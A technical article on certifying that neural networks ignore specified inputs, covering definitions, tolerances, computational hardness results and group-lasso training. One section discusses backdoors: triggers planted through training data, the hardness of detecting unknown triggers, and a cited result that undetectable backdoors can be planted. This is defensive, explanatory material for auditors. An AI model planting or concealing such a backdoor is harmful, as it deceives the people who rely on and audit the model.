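# Certifying that a neural network ignores specified input features

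## What it means for a network to ignore an input

A neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. Training adjusts the network's many internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Banks use neural networks to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to estimate risk. In many of these uses, some input should not affect the result. A lender may have to show that an applicant's sex does not change the credit score, and a security engineer may have to show that a secret field does not alter an output that outsiders can see. Certifying that a network ignores a feature means giving another party evidence of this that they can check.

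The demand comes mainly from fairness and security. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, expected public concern about biased software to bring regulation and strict audits. The obvious remedy is to delete the input, since a network that never receives a number cannot respond to it. But an auditor who examines another company's model cannot retrain it. In a photograph or a text there is often no single input to delete, because many pixels or words carry the feature together. Sometimes the feature also has a legitimate job: Urban and colleagues imagine a lender that may take age into account only above a certain threshold, so the network needs to know the age and the certificate has to cover everyone below the threshold. (Deletion also leaves in place other inputs, such as a ZIP code, that can stand in for the missing one.)

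### A small network

In a feedforward ReLU network, numbers pass from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden or output node multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. A hidden node then applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output is the score. A decision is anything derived from the score, such as approving every application that scores at least 1 or choosing the class with the largest score.

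Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x2 + 1) + 1

The example network has one hidden layer of four nodes and computes the score ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x2 + 1) + 1. The score depends on x2 only when x2 is below −1. The second and third terms always sum to x2. When x2 is at least −1, the fourth term subtracts x2 + 1 and the final bias adds 1 back, so everything involving x2 cancels and the score is ReLU(x1), even though all three weights on x2 are non-zero. When x2 is below −1, the fourth term is zero, which leaves a contribution of x2 + 1. At x2 = −3, for example, that contribution is −2.

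So the network ignores x2 completely when x2 is between −1 and 1, even though its weights are non-zero. Someone who tested only values in that range would wrongly expect the network to ignore x2 at −3 too.

### The exact definition and its three names

Let the domain be the set of inputs that a claim covers. A network f does not depend on a named feature over that domain if

f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ in the domain that agree everywhere outside the feature.

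A counterexample is therefore a pair of inputs, such as (2, 0) and (2, −3) in the small network, which have scores 2 and 0. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain why a single input is not enough. If the claim concerns small changes to one known picture, the correct class is known in advance, so one run of the network can expose a violation. A claim about all inputs comes with no known correct class, so the checker has to run the network twice and compare the results.

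Three fields arrived at this definition separately. Security researchers call it non-interference, following *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982), which deals with computers that have many users. One group of users does not interfere with another if its commands have no effect on what the other group sees. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) applies the idea to networks by dividing the inputs into public and secret ones and requiring equal outputs whenever the public inputs are equal.

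Research on formal explanation calls this property global redundancy. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a set of features as sufficient at an input if fixing their values determines the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is globally redundant if, at every input, removing it from any sufficient set leaves a sufficient set. The set of all features is always sufficient, and applying this condition to it gives the definition above.

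In program analysis, an ignored input is called an unused input. Urban and Müller, in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, give the example of a short program that should check whether a student has passed English, mathematics and science. Two programming mistakes leave the English and science marks unused. The unused inputs here are bugs, which the analysis is meant to find. Urban and colleagues later applied the same definition to neural networks, where it became a fairness guarantee.

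Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the noninterference specifications behind a range of formally verified systems and found that they differed despite the shared name, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what each one implies for security. The definition for neural networks needs the same care because it also has several useful variants, which are not interchangeable.

### Tolerances, decisions, single inputs and shares

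We can compare the variants by using the small network on a wider domain, with x1 from 0 to 10 and x2 from −3 to 1, and approving every score of at least 1.

The pair above shows that exact non-dependence fails here. Wurm regards the exact condition as the wrong one for trained models because a network will fail it if the secret feature correlates with anything in the training data, typically by a margin too small to matter. The usual solution is to allow a tolerance δ and require |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ. Bassan and colleagues give a definition of this form for networks with numerical outputs. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) do something similar for ordinary programs, asking how much an input affects the outcome instead of whether the program uses it. On the wide domain the x2 terms contribute between −2 and 0, so the small network passes with δ = 2 and fails with any smaller δ. Exact non-dependence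 is the case δ = 0, and it implies the condition for every larger δ. If a network ignores two features to within δ each, and each input can take any value in its range regardless of the others, changing both features at once is only guaranteed to change the output by at most 2δ.

We can also require only that an input never changes the decision. Boetius and Leue call this dependency fairness, which requires the same class for every value of a sensitive attribute. If the score never changes, the decision doesn't either, but the score can change without changing the decision. For x1 between 5 and 10, the score can change by 2 but never falls below 3, so everyone is approved. A certificate of this kind no longer holds if the lender raises the threshold to 6.

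A tolerance of δ on the score guarantees an unchanged decision only for applicants whose score is more than δ from the threshold. For example, at x1 = 1.005, moving x2 from 0 to −1.01 lowers the score by 0.01, from 1.005 to 0.995, which turns an approval into a refusal.

An individual applicant may care only whether a different value of x2 would have changed their own result. At (5, 0), no permitted value of x2 changes the decision, but at (2, 0), changing x2 to −3 does. The global claim is that the local claim holds at every input, so a single local failure refutes it.

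Local certificates that a network ignores each of two features do not certify that it ignores the pair. Consider a network that returns 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both to 1 makes the output 1.

Networks often receive a category such as sex as several inputs, one per value, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. No two valid records differ in just one of those inputs, so a claim that the network ignores one of them alone is trivially true. The feature named in the claim has to be the whole group.

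Finally, one can require only that the network ignore the feature for a share of inputs, but that share depends on how it is counted. Urban and colleagues count the inputs for which no change in the feature can alter the decision. In the small network, x2 can affect the decision only when x1 lies between 1 and 3, which is 20% of its range, so x2 cannot affect the decision for the other 80% of applicants. In Urban and colleagues' own toy example, a credit network with two inputs, age affects the outcome for requested amounts that make up 21% of the input space, while their analysis leaves another quarter of the space unexamined. They add that the percentage would shift if some amounts were more common than others. The completion count of Bassan and colleagues instead measures how often the prediction stays the same when the free features are redrawn at random. If x2 is redrawn uniformly in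 the small network, the decision stays the same 14 times out of 15, or about 93%. A vendor could therefore truthfully report either 80% or 93% for the same network, domain and threshold.

### Why the domain matters

The simplest domain is a box, in which each feature can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Realistic inputs usually fill only a small part of the box. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels is noise, and a table of medical records contains nobody with a very large waist and a very low body mass index.

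A domain that is too wide includes counterexamples that will never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports that methods that vary one feature while holding the rest fixed have been criticized for evaluating the model on "impossible data points". Boetius and Leue describe a definition of robustness that allows for such cases by giving the network an extra class for flagging unreliable inputs. If x2 in the small network is an age rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the failure at −3 affects no applicant, though it would matter if a supplier changed the units.

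Restricting the domain to inputs that actually occur can cause a worse problem, because a narrower domain contains fewer pairs to compare and the certificate therefore rules out less. Suppose that x1 and x2 are equal in every real record. Then no two records agree on x1 and differ on x2, so there are no pairs to compare and *every* network satisfies the definition, including one that just returns x2.

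If a network does not depend on an input over a large domain, it also does not depend on it over any smaller domain inside that one, which is a good reason to prefer a box where possible. A counterexample in a small domain is also a counterexample in any larger domain containing it, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether the network will ever receive anything like it.

### Three claims that sound alike

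The claim discussed so far is that the model does not respond to the feature. People often support this claim with evidence that the feature does not help predict the outcome, or that the output carries no information about the feature, but those are different claims.

Whether a network responds to a feature depends only on the function it computes and the domain of that function, not on data about people. This is separate from whether the feature helps to predict the outcome, which is a fact about the world and does not depend on any model. A network can ignore a highly predictive feature, as any constant network does, or respond to a useless one because it fitted noise during training.

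"Helps to predict" is also ambiguous. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes features that are informative on their own from features that are informative once the others are known, and shows that neither property implies the other. If the outcome is whether two fair coins match, the second coin alone doesn't help predict it, but the two coins together determine it. A duplicate of an informative column is useful alone but adds nothing once the original is known.

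Feature-importance scores need careful interpretation. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) splits these scores into a direct part, which concerns the model's mechanism, and an associative part, which does not. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing importance scores, cautions that scores based on prediction error measure a model's reliance on a feature under one particular way of disturbing the data, which differs from statistical dependence in general. Even a score of zero may not establish that the model ignores the feature, since the model's response to it can raise the error for some people and lower it for others, leaving the average unchanged.

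The third claim involves both the model and the population. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people in an American health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, in two ways. The first gives zero credit to any feature whose value never changes the output, which is the same condition as non-dependence, so body mass index received none. The second takes account of correlations in the data, and it gave body mass index some credit because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model uses. Both results are correct, because the model does not respond to body mass index but an observer can still infer something about it from the output.

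A model can also respond to an input without its output carrying any information about that input. Suppose a test marks one group 5 points too low and the groups are otherwise alike. A model that adds 5 points for members of that group responds to membership, and the correction removes any information about membership from its output. If the model ignored membership, its scores would keep the 5-point gap. Someone who wants the third claim, that the output carries no information about membership, may therefore have to give up the first, that the model ignores membership.

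Goguen and Meseguer recognized the gap between the two at the start, stating that their approach does not address breaches in which someone infers forbidden information, logically or statistically, from allowed information. Wurm proposes a condition closer to the third claim, output indistinguishability, under which every output that one population can receive must lie within δ of some output that the other can receive, and vice versa. Wurm's interpretation, that an observer of the output cannot separate the populations by more than δ, is too strong because the condition compares which outputs are possible and disregards how often they occur. If one group is approved 99 times in 100 and the other once in 100, both groups can receive both outputs, so the condition holds even with δ = 0, but an observer can make a very good guess at someone's group from a single decision.

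### Four questions to ask of a certificate

A certificate that a network ignores x2 must at least state the domain it covers. For the small network, the claim is true when x2 is between −1 and 1 but false on the wider range.

The meaning of a certificate also depends on how large a tolerance δ it allows and whether that tolerance applies to scores or to decisions. On the wide domain, setting δ to 2 turns a failure into a pass. But if the threshold for approval is a score of 1, that pass guarantees very little, because a change of 2 in the score can reverse the decision.

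The algebra above proves the result for every value of x2 from −1 upwards, whereas a test checks only the pairs tried. Someone who tried 50 random pairs from the wide domain, changing only x2 within each pair, would still have about a 3% chance of seeing no change in the decision. Proof is better evidence, but it can take a great deal of computation for large networks.

Anyone who can run a network twice can confirm a counterexample to the claim that it ignores an input. Confirming that no counterexample exists generally requires the weights, which a vendor may decline to share. A regulator would then have to rely on the vendor's word or on tests run without access to the weights.

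## Theory: linear models, nonlinear models and the cost of deciding

In some models, the weights directly show whether the output depends on the specified features. For other models, even ones with a single layer and yes-or-no inputs, no known method can decide this quickly in every case.

### Linear scores

A linear score has the form f(x) = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b, where wi is the weight on feature i and b is a constant. If two inputs differ only in feature i, by an amount t, their scores differ by wi·t. A score with wi = 0 therefore ignores feature i on every domain. If wi is not zero, any two inputs that differ only in feature i are a counterexample. So if the domain contains such a pair, the score ignores feature i if and only if wi = 0.

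This makes a linear score easy to audit, even for someone who cannot see the weights. The auditor changes the feature once and divides the change in score by the change in the feature. The result is wi, which is the same everywhere. If the feature can vary over a range of length r while the others stay fixed, the score changes by at most |wi|·r, which gives the tolerance. For example, if age in years has a weight of 0.002, the score changes by at most 0.1 over a fifty-year range.

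The equivalence fails when one input is determined by the others. Suppose a loan form records income from work (x1), income from investments (x2) and total income (x3), so that x3 = x1 + x2 in every record. The score x1 + x2 − x3 has three non-zero weights, but it is zero for everybody. A developer could add any multiple of it to another score without changing any result, so the weight on total income could be any number. Non-dependence on total income holds trivially because no two records differ only in that input.

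Categories split across several inputs have the same problem. If sex takes up two inputs, changing a person's recorded sex replaces one weight with the other in the score. The score doesn't depend on sex when the two weights are equal. If both are 0.7, the model adds 0.7 to everyone's score, which has the same effect as adding 0.7 to the constant b. An auditor who only looked for non-zero weights would wrongly report that the model uses sex.

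### From scores to decisions

A linear classifier, also called a perceptron, approves a case when its linear score reaches a threshold. Take three inputs a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and the rule

2a + 2b + c ≥ 2.

The first two terms add up to 0, 2 or 4. If they add up to 0, c can only raise the total to 1, which is still a refusal. If they add up to 2 or 4, the case passes without c. The decision therefore never depends on c, although c has a weight of 1. With the same weights but a threshold of 3, the decision can depend on c. When a = 1 and b = 0, the total is 2 without c and 3 with it, so the case passes only with c.

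An input with a positive weight w affects the decision if the other inputs can produce a sum that falls short of the threshold by w or less. If the other inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, their possible sums fill an interval, so we can check this condition quickly by comparing the interval's endpoints with the threshold. If they are binary, n inputs can produce as many as 2^n separate sums, and we have to determine whether any of them meets the condition.

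This is closely related to subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target T. Bassan and colleagues turn any such problem into a perceptron. Each number becomes the weight of one yes-or-no input, one extra input gets a weight of 1/2, and the threshold is T + 1/4. If some of the numbers add up to exactly T, turning on their inputs gives a score 1/4 below the threshold, so the extra input changes the decision. If no combination gives T, every total is either at most T − 1 or at least T + 1, so adding 1/2 never moves the score across the threshold. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9, the perceptron depends on the extra input when T = 12, because 3 + 9 = 12, and ignores it when T = 10.

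Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the time to answer them grows with their size. A question is in P if some algorithm answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" has one. Subset sum is in NP because the right subset proves a "yes", while non-dependence of a perceptron is in co-NP because a counterexample proves a "no". Subset sum is also NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. The translation by Bassan and colleagues therefore makes non-dependence co-NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

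The perceptron result relies on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can keep a table of all reachable sums. A perceptron with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and whole-number weights between −127 and 127 has at most 127,001 different sums, so filling in the table takes about 127 million simple steps. The same method can easily certify a scorecard that awards whole points for each answer.

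Checking whether the extra input matters for a single applicant is easier still, because it only requires evaluating the perceptron twice. For a set of free inputs, Bassan and colleagues note that it is enough to set each one to the value that raises the score most, then to the value that lowers it most, and see whether the decision changes. A lender with a linear model can therefore always tell an applicant whether a feature affected their own result, but may be unable to tell a regulator whether it could affect any applicant's.

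### One minimal set of features

Bassan and colleagues also prove that every function f of yes-or-no inputs has exactly one minimal set of features that determines its output at every input. If two sets S1 and S2 each determine the output, then so do the features they share. For any two inputs x and x′ that agree on the shared features, there is a third input z that matches x on S1 and x′ on S2. Then f(x) = f(z) because x and z agree on S1, and f(z) = f(x′) because z and x′ agree on S2, so f(x) = f(x′). Two different minimal sets therefore cannot exist, because the features they share would form a smaller set that determines the output.

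Every feature therefore either belongs to the minimal set, in which case changing it alone changes the output for some input, or never affects the output. An auditor can find the minimal set by starting with all the features and trying to remove each one in turn, leaving it out if the remaining features are still sufficient. The features can be tested in any order, and each needs only one check.

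The argument requires z to be in the domain. A box always contains z, but a domain with tied inputs may not. If x1 and x2 are equal in every record, a model that returns x1 also returns x2. Either feature alone determines the output, so there are two minimal sets, and we cannot tell from the data which feature the model uses.

A single input can have very many minimal sets. Bassan and colleagues consider a function that returns 1 when at least half of its features are 1. If all the features are 1, fixing any half of them guarantees that result. With n features, the number of minimal sets at this input grows almost as fast as 2^n, and 20 features already give 184,756. This difference explains the most surprising entries in their comparison of three kinds of model.

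| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the chosen features determine the decision at one input? | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Do they determine it at every input? | polynomial time | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is a feature redundant at one input? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Π2P-complete |
| Is it redundant at every input? | polynomial time | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
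| What share of completions keeps the decision? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one yes-or-no feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice on a path. The most familiar kind is a decision tree. Checking whether a tree ignores a feature means comparing every pair of leaves with opposite decisions. If the paths to two such leaves conflict only on that feature, the tree does not ignore it. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 pairs, so the check is quick.

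Π2P is one level above co-NP. It contains questions of the form "for every u, is there a v such that …?", and the hardest of them would probably stay hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question in one step. For a multilayer network, deciding whether a feature is redundant at one input is in Π2P, because redundancy is a condition on every sufficient set and there may be exponentially many of them. The global question is easier because there is only one minimal sufficient set to find. #P-complete problems require an exact count and are harder than those in Π2P, although random sampling can estimate the corresponding proportion with little computation.

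The global entries for perceptrons and multilayer networks are the same throughout the table, so by this measure, hidden layers don't make it any harder to show that a model ignores a feature. But the table doesn't show that small weights make the problem easier for perceptrons and not for multilayer networks.

### Why ReLU networks are hard

Wurm proves the corresponding result for the numerical output of a ReLU network. The proof begins by turning non-dependence into a question about two networks. For the small network of the previous section, define

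N1(x1, x2, x2′) = f(x1, x2) and N2(x1, x2, x2′) = f(x1, x2′).

Each is a copy of f that disregards one of its three inputs. The original network ignores x2 exactly when N1 and N2 agree everywhere. Here they don't: at (2, 0, −3), N1 gives 2 and N2 gives 0. Building the copies takes time proportional to the size of the network, so any program that can decide whether two networks are equivalent can also decide non-dependence. (Practical verifiers use the same idea under the name of a twin network.)

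To place the problem in co-NP, Wurm has to show that every failure has a short proof. A counterexample consists of real numbers, which could have infinitely many digits. But once we specify which hidden nodes are on and which are off, a ReLU network is linear, and finding a counterexample becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The list of on and off settings is therefore a short proof. Searching through all such lists is impractical, because a network with 100 hidden nodes has a twin with 200, which gives 2^200 lists, more than 10^60. Wurm's definition covers all real inputs, but the argument also works if the claim is restricted to a box, since that only adds a few linear conditions.

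To show that the problem is among the hardest in co-NP, Wurm builds a network from a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three statements with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once. This problem, called 3-SAT, is NP-complete. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and works as follows:

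- For each variable, one pair of hidden nodes produces a signal that is 1 when the variable is true, and another pair a signal that is 1 when it is false. At the halfway value of 1/2, both signals are 0.
- For each clause, a pair of nodes in the next layer adds up the signals of its statements and caps the sum at 1.
- The network adds up the results for all m clauses, subtracts m − 1 and applies ReLU.

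When every input is 0 or 1, the sum over clauses equals the number of satisfied clauses. At any other input, the sum never exceeds the number satisfied by the nearest assignment of zeros and ones, so fractional inputs cannot raise the maximum. The final output is therefore 1 at any assignment that satisfies the whole formula. If no assignment does, the sum never exceeds m − 1 and the output is 0 everywhere.

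For the clauses "a or b" and "not a", setting a = 0 and b = 1 satisfies both, so the network outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. At a = b = 1/2 it outputs 0. If we add a third clause, "not b", no assignment satisfies more than two of the three, so the output is at most ReLU(2 − 2) = 0 and the network is constant. In general, the network ignores all its inputs exactly when the formula has no solution, so deciding non-dependence for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete.

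This construction names every input as secret, but the problem is no easier with a single named feature, as a network from Wurm's proof about monotonicity shows. The network takes the formula network's output g(z) and one more input t between 0 and 1, and returns ReLU(g(z) − t). If the formula has no solution, g is always 0, so the output is 0 whatever t is. If it has one, the output at that solution is 1 − t, which changes with t.

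None of these networks has a weight larger than 2 in absolute value, so rounding the weights, which works for the perceptron, does not help here. If NP ≠ co-NP, as most researchers expect, no proof format can supply a short, quickly checkable proof for every network that ignores a feature. A vendor might know that its network ignores a feature and still have only a very long proof of it.

### Does allowing a tolerance make the problem harder?

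Wurm objects that trained networks fail exact non-dependence by trivial margins, and also claims that the version practitioners want, which allows a tolerance, is one level harder. The second claim holds only for output indistinguishability, which compares two populations and requires that for every input from one, there is an input from the other whose output lies within δ. (The smallest such δ is called the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of outputs.) Wurm proves that this problem is in Π2P, because of the switch from "for every" to "there is", and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class.

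The pairwise condition |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ contains a single "for all", and by Wurm's general lemma every statement of that form about a ReLU network is in co-NP. The same networks can be used to prove that it is co-NP-complete. In the example with t, the output either never changes or changes by 1, so a method that could decide the question with δ = 1/2 would solve 3-SAT. For a larger δ, the same argument works after multiplying the output by a suitable constant. In complexity terms, the tolerance therefore does not make the problem harder. Neither does requiring the decision to stay the same, since Wurm shows that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether swapping a protected attribute can ever change the predicted class.

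Output indistinguishability is also a poor substitute for non-dependence with a tolerance. Suppose a network computes |x − s|, where x lies between 0 and 1 and s is 0 or 1. The score is x when s = 0 and 1 − x when s = 1. Both groups can receive every score from 0 to 1, so output indistinguishability holds with δ = 0. But for a person with x = 0, changing s from 0 to 1 moves the score from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. Wurm is right that exact non-dependence is too strict for most networks that have learned from the feature. The pairwise condition with a positive δ relaxes it without moving the problem to a harder complexity class.

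### A named feature and an unknown trigger

A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants in a network, typically through its training data. When an input contains a pattern called a trigger, such as a small patch of colored pixels, the network returns a result the attacker chose. Otherwise it works normally. Since the trigger should not affect the result, checking for a backdoor can look like another case of certifying that a network ignores part of its input.

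The difference is that the auditor doesn't know the pattern. In Wurm's version of the problem, the auditor knows the location of the patch and a finite list of possible values for each of its pixels, and must decide whether some pattern forces the chosen class for every input that carries it. This problem is Σ2P-complete, where Σ2P consists of the complements of the problems in Π2P and lies on the same level of the polynomial hierarchy. As a result, no complete method can settle it with a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary network verifier, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are equal.

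A certificate of non-dependence would take less computation and give a stronger guarantee. If the decision ignores all the pixels in the patch, no pattern there can change any result. But image classifiers can rarely meet this condition, because those pixels are often useful for classification. The auditor then has to allow legitimate use of the patch while ruling out a particular kind of misuse, which makes the problem harder.

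Many scanners look for triggers by adjusting pixel values continuously, and Wurm shows that this can produce false alarms. In the network built from a formula, setting a variable to 1/2 makes it neither true nor false. A clause can then be unsatisfied even though every assignment of true and false values would satisfy it, so a scanner may report a trigger that no permitted pixel values could produce. It is an open question whether the continuous version of the problem is also Σ2P-complete.

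These results concern the worst case. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor a network so that no efficient test distinguishes it from an honestly trained one.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Completeness results don't give running times. To get them, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. In both, the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than n.

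The new algorithms do not affect the co-NP-completeness results above, because those results use translations between problems and do not depend on exactly how long 3-SAT takes. The algorithms are also far from polynomial, and P versus NP remains open, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Specific lower bounds have lost their support. Wurm's construction turns a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs, so the hypothesis would have implied that deciding non-dependence takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. That conclusion now has no proof. Work on related verification problems has the same difficulty. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) lists the hypothesis among its tools, together with the bounds it implies for finding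 groups of mutually connected points in a graph. Any running-time bound derived this way needs a new argument, but it may still be true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

The same post explains that the OpenAI algorithm does not speed up subset sum, because translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithms for subset sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so the perceptron question takes as long to answer as before, at least when the weights have many digits.

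OpenAI's algorithm will not make certification tools faster either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm will never beat the technique behind today's practical 3-SAT solvers.

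### Hardness that survives noise

The perceptron built from subset sum is hard because the answer depends on whether some weights add up to exactly T rather than T + 1. Training is noisy, so such exact sums might be too fragile to matter in trained networks. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested this idea for a basic verification question, whether a network's output stays at or below a given limit for every input in a box.

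In Soltanalian's model, an adversary chooses a network, and random noise then shifts every weight and bias independently. The noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, while the original weights are at most 1 in absolute value. The theorem rules out any sound and complete verifier whose average running time is polynomial for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each hidden node receives at most three inputs.

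The proof relies on a wide margin instead of fragile coincidences. It starts from formulas known to fall into one of two cases: either some assignment satisfies all m clauses, or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied. Telling these cases apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian translates each formula into a network whose largest output is one third of the greatest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. This output is at least m/60 above the limit in the first case and at least m/60 below it in the second. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at a lower rate, so the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). In simulations at a much higher noise level of 0.042, a small network kept its answer about 70% of the time, while 128 copies joined together kept theirs 99% of the time.

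The theorem is about a limit on the output, so it does not directly cover non-dependence. If a network ignores a feature because all the weights on it are zero, noise in those weights will usually make the network respond to it very slightly. Exact non-dependence is therefore not a sensible requirement for noisy weights, but non-dependence within a tolerance is. Extending the theorem to that version would require networks whose responses to the named feature differ by a similarly wide margin.

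Soltanalian's result is also a worst-case result, so it does not establish how hard the problem is for networks produced by ordinary training. It does not rule out fast exact methods in special cases, such as when the number of inputs is fixed or when only a limited number of hidden nodes can switch between on and off within the domain.

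## Evidence from the weights: sparsity penalties and training for non-dependence

The hardness results above apply to networks that might use a feature in any way. If the weights that connect the feature to the network are all absent or zero, anyone who can read the weights can certify non-dependence almost instantly. Developers can delete these connecting weights or train the network with a penalty that pushes them to zero.

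### A zero column

A feature's first-layer column is the list of weights connecting it to the first layer, one for each node. In the small network from the first section, x1 has the column (1, 0, 0, 0) and x2 has the column (0, 1, −1, 1).

Before applying its activation function, each first-layer node k computes a sum

zk = w1k·x1 + … + wnk·xn + bk.

If every weight in column j is zero, two inputs that differ only in feature j give each first-layer node the same sum. The later layers receive only the outputs of these nodes, so the score is also the same. A zero column therefore guarantees exact non-dependence for any domain, number of layers and activation function. Checking that the column is zero takes one comparison per first-layer node.

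A network can ignore a feature even when some weights in that feature's column are non-zero. In the small network, three of the weights in x2's column are non-zero, but the network ignores x2 when x2 is between −1 and 1. Other networks with a non-zero column ignore the feature on all real inputs. For example, if two nodes both compute ReLU(x2) and have output weights of 1 and −1, their contributions always cancel. An auditor who finds a non-zero column therefore needs another method to determine whether the network ignores the feature.

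The guarantee also requires that the feature has no other route to the output. Some networks have skip connections, which carry the inputs past the first layer to a later one. Preprocessing can also create a route, for example if a program divides every record by its total before passing it to the network. The record (2, 0) becomes (1, 0) and (2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5), so changing x2 alters the first entry, which still reaches the network when all the weights in x2's column are zero. Using an applicant's sex to fill in a missing income causes the same problem. The auditor therefore has to read all the code between the application form and the score.

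For a category that takes up several inputs, the columns only have to be equal, just like the weights in a linear score.

A developer can also set a column's weights to zero after training, which has the same effect as setting the feature to 0 for everybody. If the feature is age in years, the network would treat every applicant as 0 years old, so the developer should first multiply the column by a typical age, such as 40, and add the result to the biases. The edited network ignores age completely, but it may be less accurate because its other weights were trained with age available.

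### Why the penalty has to apply to whole columns

A sparsity penalty is an extra term in the training objective that grows with the size of the weights. The best-known one is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights times a constant λ that sets its strength. Statisticians call linear regression with this penalty the lasso, and it often sets many weights to exactly zero.

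In a linear model, each feature has one weight, so setting that weight to zero removes the feature. Dinh and Ho (2020) point out in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* that a network keeps a feature until all of that feature's first-layer weights are zero, and that the L1 penalty does not push those weights to zero together. If a feature had 64 such weights and each had an independent 90% chance of ending at zero, all 64 would be zero only about 0.1% of the time.

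The group lasso instead penalizes the length of each column:

λ(‖w1‖ + … + ‖wn‖),

where ‖wj‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in column j. To minimize the prediction loss plus this penalty, developers can use proximal gradient descent, which has two parts at every step. An ordinary gradient step first reduces the prediction loss. The proximal step then replaces each column w with

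max(0, 1 − ηλ/‖w‖)·w,

where η is the learning rate. This shortens every column by ηλ, and any column that was no longer than ηλ becomes exactly zero.

For example, the column (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has a length of about 0.346. With η = 0.1 and λ = 3.5, the group step shortens columns by 0.35, so this one becomes zero. An L1 penalty with λ = 2 has almost the same value for this column (1.20 instead of 1.21), but its proximal step moves each weight 0.2 towards zero and leaves (0.1, 0, 0, 0), so the feature still enters the network. The group step shortens a longer column such as (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), which has length 1, to (0.39, −0.52, 0, 0).

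Without the proximal step, even the group lasso rarely produces exact zeros. The gradient of ‖w‖ has length 1 however short the column is, so ordinary gradient descent moves the column by the full ηλ each time and can overshoot. With ηλ = 0.35, the penalty alone would move a single weight from 0.1 to −0.25, then back to 0.1, and so on. A lower learning rate makes the swings smaller, but the weight still doesn't settle at zero. *Ensembled sparse-input hierarchical networks for high-dimensional datasets* (2020) notes that Adam, a common training algorithm, does not reach exact zeros either. In *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) applied a group penalty directly to the attention heads of a small language model, but the penalty did not zero out the heads at any strength they tried.

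A common remedy is to set every weight below some cutoff to zero after training. This gives a valid certificate for the edited network, but the developer then has to remeasure its accuracy and make sure the edited network is the version in use.

### LassoNet, stochastic gates and D-Gating

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, control each feature through a single number. Their model adds a linear score to an ordinary network, f(x) = θ1x1 + … + θnxn + g(x), so every feature has a skip weight θj as well as a first-layer column in g. Training minimizes the prediction loss plus λ(|θ1| + … + |θn|), subject to the constraint

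|wjk| ≤ M·|θj| for every first-layer node k.

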